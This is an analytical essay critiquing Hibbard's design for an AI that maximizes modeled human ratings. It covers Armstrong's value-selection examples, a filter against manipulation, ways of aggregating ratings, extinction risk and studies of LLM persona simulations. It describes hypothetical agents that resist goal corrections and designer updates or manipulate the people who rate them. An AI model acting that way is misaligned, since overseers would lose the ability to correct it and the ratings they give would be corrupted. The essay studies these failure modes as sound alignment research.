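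Hibbard says that his proof does not apply to the value updates, because they are part of the agent's definition rather than actions it chooses. He is correct, but the reasoning behind the proof still creates a problem for his proposal. An agent that refuses to adopt a new goal because its current goal would suffer has the same reason to cancel a goal change that its designers have scheduled. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of their own result, and say that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. Such an agent will also resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it goes along with such corrections despite the default incentive to resist them.

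### Armstrong's cake and death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) names the problem and gives a small example. An agent assigns equal probability to two theories, that baking cakes is good and that causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which theory is right.

If the agent asks, it expects to be told "cake" half the time and to bake one cake, worth 0.5 by its present, divided values. The other half of the time it expects to be told "death" and to cause three deaths, worth 1.5 by the same values. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The mistake is to judge later actions by present values. If the agent judged each outcome by the values it would hold after the answer, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and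 it would ask.

But using later values gives the agent a reason to influence them. Suppose it already knows that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, it would instead try to be told "cake". Armstrong notes that an agent could steer the answers without surgery, by asking leading questions or by choosing moments when people are tired.

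Hibbard faces the same choice. If present people judge the future, the agent may resist the update, and if future people judge it, the agent may change them. Armstrong's condition for avoiding both problems is that no action may change the agent's expected view of which values are correct, even given some further fact about the world. He says it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies it.

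He also offers a more practical method, which compensates the agent whenever its values change. If it expects 80 from its old utility function and 60 from the new one, the change comes with a bonus of 20. If it manipulates people so that it expects 95 from the new function, the bonus becomes a penalty of 15. The total is 80 either way, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the change or steering it. However, it also has no reason to protect the machinery that updates its values, and may dismantle it for spare parts. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

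### The self-modeling agent

In the book, Hibbard instead proposes what he calls a self-modeling agent. It looks back over its history, works out how well things went after each action, and learns to predict that value for its next action, rather than planning through a tree of futures. For each action, people as they were just before it judge everything that followed, so the raters change as the history goes on. In the MIRI interview, Hibbard says this removes the conflict because updating is part of the value function the agent learns.

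The equations seem to leave the conflict in place. Today's people still judge the whole future that follows today's action. In the farming example, they give 0.5 to the future in which the agent keeps updating and 0.8 to the one in which it stops, so stopping scores higher. The agent might never discover this, since it learns from experience and may have tried nothing similar. Hibbard also removes direct changes to the agent's program from its list of actions, but he accepts that a simple filter cannot remove indirect ones, such as building another machine to make the change. He claims only that the design makes such changes less likely.

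The self-modeling agent also has a filter against manipulation. Let R(n) be the discounted average rating that people, as they are at step n, give to everything since an action at step i. The filter compares it with the rating from people just before the action:

δ(n) = R(n) − R(i − 1)

Both groups rate the same events using the same environment model, so a positive δ means that people have become easier to please. Designers choose one of three tests, and an action that fails the chosen test gets a value of 0. The first and strictest test requires δ to be zero or less at every later step. The second requires only that the δ values add up to zero or less. The third multiplies the first δ after the action by 1, the second by 2 and so on, so that later changes count for more, and requires the weighted sum to be zero or less. If the δ values are −0.2, 0 and 0.1, the action passes the second test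 because the plain sum is −0.1, but it fails the third because the weighted sum is −0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.1.

Brain surgery fails all three tests, with a δ of 0.95, but the people rating it beforehand had already given it only 0.05. The filter is more useful when those people miss the change. For example, they might give a future 0.8 because they do not notice during their visit that the agent has made its residents docile. If the docile residents give it 1.0, the difference of 0.2 reveals the change.

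However, δ measures how ratings changed after an action, not whether the action caused the change. Suppose average ratings moved up or down at random by equal amounts at each step, for reasons unrelated to the agent. After 100 steps, only about 8 percent of harmless actions would still pass the strictest test. About half would pass each of the other two tests, which is tolerable if the errors fall evenly on all harmless actions. A steady trend in ratings is worse, as the farming example shows. The grandchildren give the future without farming 0.9, where today's people gave it 0.5, so the filter assigns zero to the action that let the agent follow the grandchildren's values. The action that blocks the update passes the filter, because the grandchildren like its result less than today's people do.

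The filter cannot distinguish manipulation from education, for a similar reason. A school and a propaganda campaign might both raise people's ratings of the same events from 0.5 to 0.7, and the filter would treat them alike. They differ in how people came to change their minds, including whether those people heard honest reasons and could have refused. Hibbard says education is a major cause of changes in human values, and he expects an AI guided by those values to provide more of it. Yet if people rated a future with new schools at 0.8 beforehand, and the graduates came to rate it at 0.9, his strictest test would give building the schools a value of zero.

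## Third case: a population that disagrees, dies and grows

In these examples, everyone in a generation agrees. Real people would rate the same future very differently, but the agent needs a single number, so Hibbard has to decide how to combine the ratings and whose to include.

### One number from many ratings

The simplest rule is to average everyone's ratings. Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's subjective values. But an agent that could not combine them would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator. He compares the scale from 0 to 1 to "one person, one vote", because each person can add only between 0 and 1 to the total.

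Using a common scale assumes that the difference between the worst future and the best matters equally to everyone, and that everyone uses the numbers in between the same way. Suppose Ana gives 0.8 to a town with church bells and 0.3 to one without, while Ben gives 0.2 and 0.9. The agent chooses the town without bells, because Ben's ratings differ by 0.7 and Ana's by 0.5. Ben may really care more, or he may just use the scale more freely, and there is no way to tell which from the numbers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), the survey that persuaded Hibbard not to rely on written values, lists such comparisons between people among the unsolved difficulties of building a machine to maximize human welfare.

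A plain average also lets large gains for many people outweigh a disaster for a few. Hibbard takes this objection from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls concluded that inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. Hibbard turns this into a rule called maximin, under which a future's utility is the lowest rating anyone gives it. The rule leaves out Rawls's other principle, that everyone has an equal right to basic liberties.

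Hibbard rejects maximin because even the most progressive societies help people other than the worst-off. It also fails if one inconsolable person rates every future at 0, since no plan can then raise the minimum. His compromise is to pass each rating through a function f before averaging:

utility = [sum over people d of f(rating by d)] / (number of people)

The function must always rise, but less and less steeply, so that raising a low rating adds more than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard does not choose a particular f. One that meets his conditions is f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, and with three people the three rules can each pick a different future:

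| Future | Ratings | Plain average | Average after f | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | **0.633** | 0.678 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.567 | **0.688** | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.635 | **0.51** |

A has the highest plain average, despite the third person's misery. Maximin selects C over B, although C gives two people 0.09 less each and the third only 0.01 more. The function f selects B.

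The choice of f is a political decision about how much the better-off should give up. It also weakens the comparison with equal votes, because with this f, moving someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while moving someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. This is the intended effect if low ratings reflect hardship. But if they reflect temperament, a rich person who tends to give low ratings will have about twice the influence of a poor person who tends to give high ones.

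### Who is on the list

The designers list the people alive when the second-stage agent starts work. The agent does not count people who might exist later, because otherwise it could raise its average by creating people who are easy to please. If ten people give a future an average of 0.6, adding ninety who would rate anything at 1 raises the average to 0.96. The fixed list removes this incentive, but it leaves out everyone not yet born. A plan that makes life pleasant for a century and miserable afterwards will score badly only if the people on the list care about their descendants.

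Hibbard therefore suggests revising the list periodically, when the agent also updates people's values. The current members would decide by consensus who counts as human, and they could admit beings created in new ways. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, raised hard cases in a written exchange with Hibbard, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012): infants born without most of their brain, people with heavily augmented minds, and minds uploaded to computers.

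A consensus could settle such cases without a definition of "human", but Hibbard does not say how much agreement it requires. If it must be unanimous, one person could keep everyone else's children off the list. If a majority is enough, it could remove a minority, who would then have no say in their own readmission. Parents answer for their young children, so a single mother of three young children in effect rates every future four times.

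If the average left out the dead, the agent would also have an incentive to kill unhappy people. Suppose nine people rate their future at 0.9 and a tenth rates it at 0.1, for an average of 0.82. Killing the tenth person would raise the average to 0.9. Hibbard instead counts the dead with a rating of 0, so killing the tenth person lowers the average to 0.81. The penalty is small because that person's rating was already low, so the rule protects the most miserable people least. Most of their protection has to come from other people's disapproval of the killing.

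The zero applies only to people who are dead at the date from which the agent takes its ratings. When present people do the rating, someone who would die under a plan is still alive to rate it, and might reasonably give more than 0 to a future in which they die peacefully at ninety and their family is secure. People who are already dead contribute the same 0 to every plan, so they do not change how an average ranks the plans. Hibbard also rejects maximin because a single dead person would fix every plan's utility at 0, leaving the agent no reason to prefer one plan to another.

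### The claim about extinction

Hibbard's main safety claim is that his agent will not cause human extinction, because nearly everyone would rate extinction close to the minimum. He was responding to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who had argued that almost any goal gives a powerful agent reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. An AI built to calculate the digits of pi might therefore destroy humanity to get more computing power. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard answers that such actions are only means to higher utility, so his agent has no reason to take them if they lead to a future rated so low.

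Muehlhauser made three objections to an earlier form of this claim. The first was that most people think some fates are worse than death, so extinction would not get the lowest rating. Hibbard accepted this and changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal". Hibbard added that people who prefer death are usually trying to escape illness, abuse or poverty, and that a powerful AI could offer them another way to escape. The concession matters only if every alternative is worse than extinction. An agent choosing between extinction, rated 0.02, and endless torture, rated 0, would choose extinction, and people might agree with that choice.

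Muehlhauser's second objection was that some people would welcome extinction if it were painless. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is a harm, and some utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Hibbard replied that Benatar's view does not accurately express human values, because natural selection has made people want to survive. Muehlhauser asked whether this excludes values that people reach by reflection. Hibbard's design cannot exclude those values, because it counts the ratings of a modeled follower of Benatar the same as anyone else's. He could have replied instead that a small minority would leave the average low. If 2 percent of people rate painless extinction at 1 and the rest rate it at 0.02, the average is about 0.04.

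The third objection was that a very powerful machine would follow its instructions literally. Muehlhauser and Helm compare it to a genie that enforces whatever moral theory it receives. A genie told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds repeating one pleasant experience. Hibbard replied that reasonable people would not value such a future, so an agent with an accurate model of them would not create it. This is a good answer because the design contains no written definition of pleasure to misread. But Muehlhauser also described a future that gives people everything they value except novelty, so one wonderful experience repeats forever. A modeled person on a short visit would see the experience but not the repetition.

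The claim also covers only plans that are sure to cause extinction, not plans that risk it. Suppose a plan has a 99 percent chance of a future that everyone rates at 0.9 and a 1 percent chance of extinction, rated 0. Its expected utility is 0.891, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed future that everyone rates at 0.8. To improve the rating from 0.8 to 0.9, the agent would accept any risk of extinction below about 11 percent, or about 7 percent with the f used above.

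People might refuse this gamble, but the agent never has them rate it. Each modeled person visits and rates one definite future at a time, and the agent then weights the ratings by probability. Someone who thinks extinction is 1,000 times as bad as a drop from the better future to the safe one would have to rate those two futures within 0.001 of each other. Few people would give such precise ratings after a short visit. The limited scale keeps one fanatic from outweighing everyone else, but it also limits how much weight anyone can give to a catastrophe.

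### Errors that averaging does not remove

Hibbard also expects averaging to filter out inconsistencies in individuals' ratings. As with misleading visualizations, this works for independent errors but not shared ones. Averaging 10,000 ratings reduces a typical random error from 0.1 to 0.001, but if the model overestimates everyone's rating by 0.05, the average will still be 0.05 too high. Shared errors are a serious risk for Hibbard's agent because it models everyone with a single program.

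Researchers have begun to measure both kinds of error by having language models imitate particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new questions as that person. Across 19 studies with 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, the imitations missed people's actual answers by about a quarter of the answer scale on average, for an accuracy of 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and those of their imitations averaged only 0.20, so the model was poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.

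The imitations' average answer to a question still differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten real people would estimate the human average as accurately. Their studies had about 700 participants each, enough to reduce independent errors to a few hundredths of a standard deviation, so most of the gap must come from errors the imitations share.

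Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results, which they have since updated using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. Given the interviews and surveys, the model matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent when given only demographic facts. People matched their own answers 79.5 percent of the time when asked again two weeks later. The richer information also cut the error in average answers from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

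These results support Hibbard's expectation that a machine can learn a lot about someone's values by observing them. However, the test was easier than Peng and colleagues' in one respect, because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The extra information also did not help the model predict choices in games played for real money, where it did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

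The errors are often largest for the people who most need an accurate model. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested imitations of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel on questions from the panel's regular surveys. The best version gave the right answer 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for a model that knew nothing about the person. Accuracy was lowest for subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns of answers.

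Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four older language models predict the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries, using survey data on 64,000 people. The models missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale, while a simple regression missed by 1.37. All the methods made their largest errors for the least satisfied people, and the language models did especially badly there.

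Hibbard's f gives the most weight to changes in these people's ratings. In the three-person example, f ranks B above A because the third person rates A at 0.1. If the model predicts 0.13 instead, the agent picks A. The same would happen in a large population if a third of the people were in the third person's position and the model overestimated each of their ratings of A by 0.03.

Rating a whole future is harder than answering a survey, which asks about one thing at a time. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) comes somewhat closer to Hibbard's task because its simulated adults evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, but a strategy is still much simpler than a future society. Hibbard's agent would also search for futures with high predicted ratings, and many of these might be unlike anything people had experienced. Hibbard assumes an AI far more capable than current ones and a much longer period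 of observation, so today's accuracy does not limit his design. But even with a more capable AI, nobody would have real ratings of such futures to compare with the predictions.

### Intrusion, majorities and owners

To predict everyone's ratings, an agent needs detailed knowledge of each person. Hibbard calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it does not match his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepts the intrusion because he expects powerful AI to be intrusive anyway and would rather it served human values. He wants developers to be open about the system and suggests a contract in which people agree to be modeled in return for having their values count. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) similarly argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation.

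Hibbard describes two ways to opt out. A person could refuse to talk to the surrogate AI but still let the system observe and model them, perhaps less accurately. Or they could refuse to be modeled at all, but then they would have no rating and would depend on other people's compassion for protection. Consent is therefore less free than it sounds, because refusing to be modeled means losing any say in what a very powerful agent does.

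People who do take part may still lose to a majority. Hibbard acknowledges that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery lasted for most of a century under the US Constitution. He relies on f to protect minorities, but for any f, a small enough minority can still lose. Suppose most people give 0.8 to a future that persecutes a minority and 0.7 to one that does not, while the minority gives them 0.05 and 0.7. A plain average favors persecution if the minority makes up less than about 13 percent of the population. The f used above lowers this threshold to about 9 percent, and a more sharply curved f would lower it further.

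In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Hibbard called hostility between groups probably the most difficult issue. He suggested "semantic surgery" on people's values to remove wishes for the extinction or subjugation of others before the agent used those values. Someone would have to decide which wishes to remove. That brings back the problem he sees in written rules, which are ambiguous and depend on the judgment of a few people.

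Hibbard's greatest worry is that AI will serve only a few people. He told MIRI that he has thought since 2001 that the largest risks from AI are political rather than technical. The same equations would work for a company that listed only its owners, and the book gives a version that weights each person in proportion to the shares they own, so people with no shares would have no weight. If an outcome raised the rating of an owner with 60 percent of the shares from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered every other shareholder's rating from 0.5 to 0, the agent would count it as an improvement.

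A single AI that served everyone would avoid competition between such systems, but it would give whoever controlled it enormous power. To address this, Hibbard proposes public education, regulation, and a legal duty on developers to represent humanity's interests and publish their designs and test results. In the interview, he suggests that an AI that takes account of everyone's values might replace direct democracy if ordinary people can no longer follow the debates of far more intelligent minds. The equations specify how the agent uses the list of people but leave open who writes that list, and Hibbard admits that the connection between the book's technical chapters and its chapter on politics is weak.
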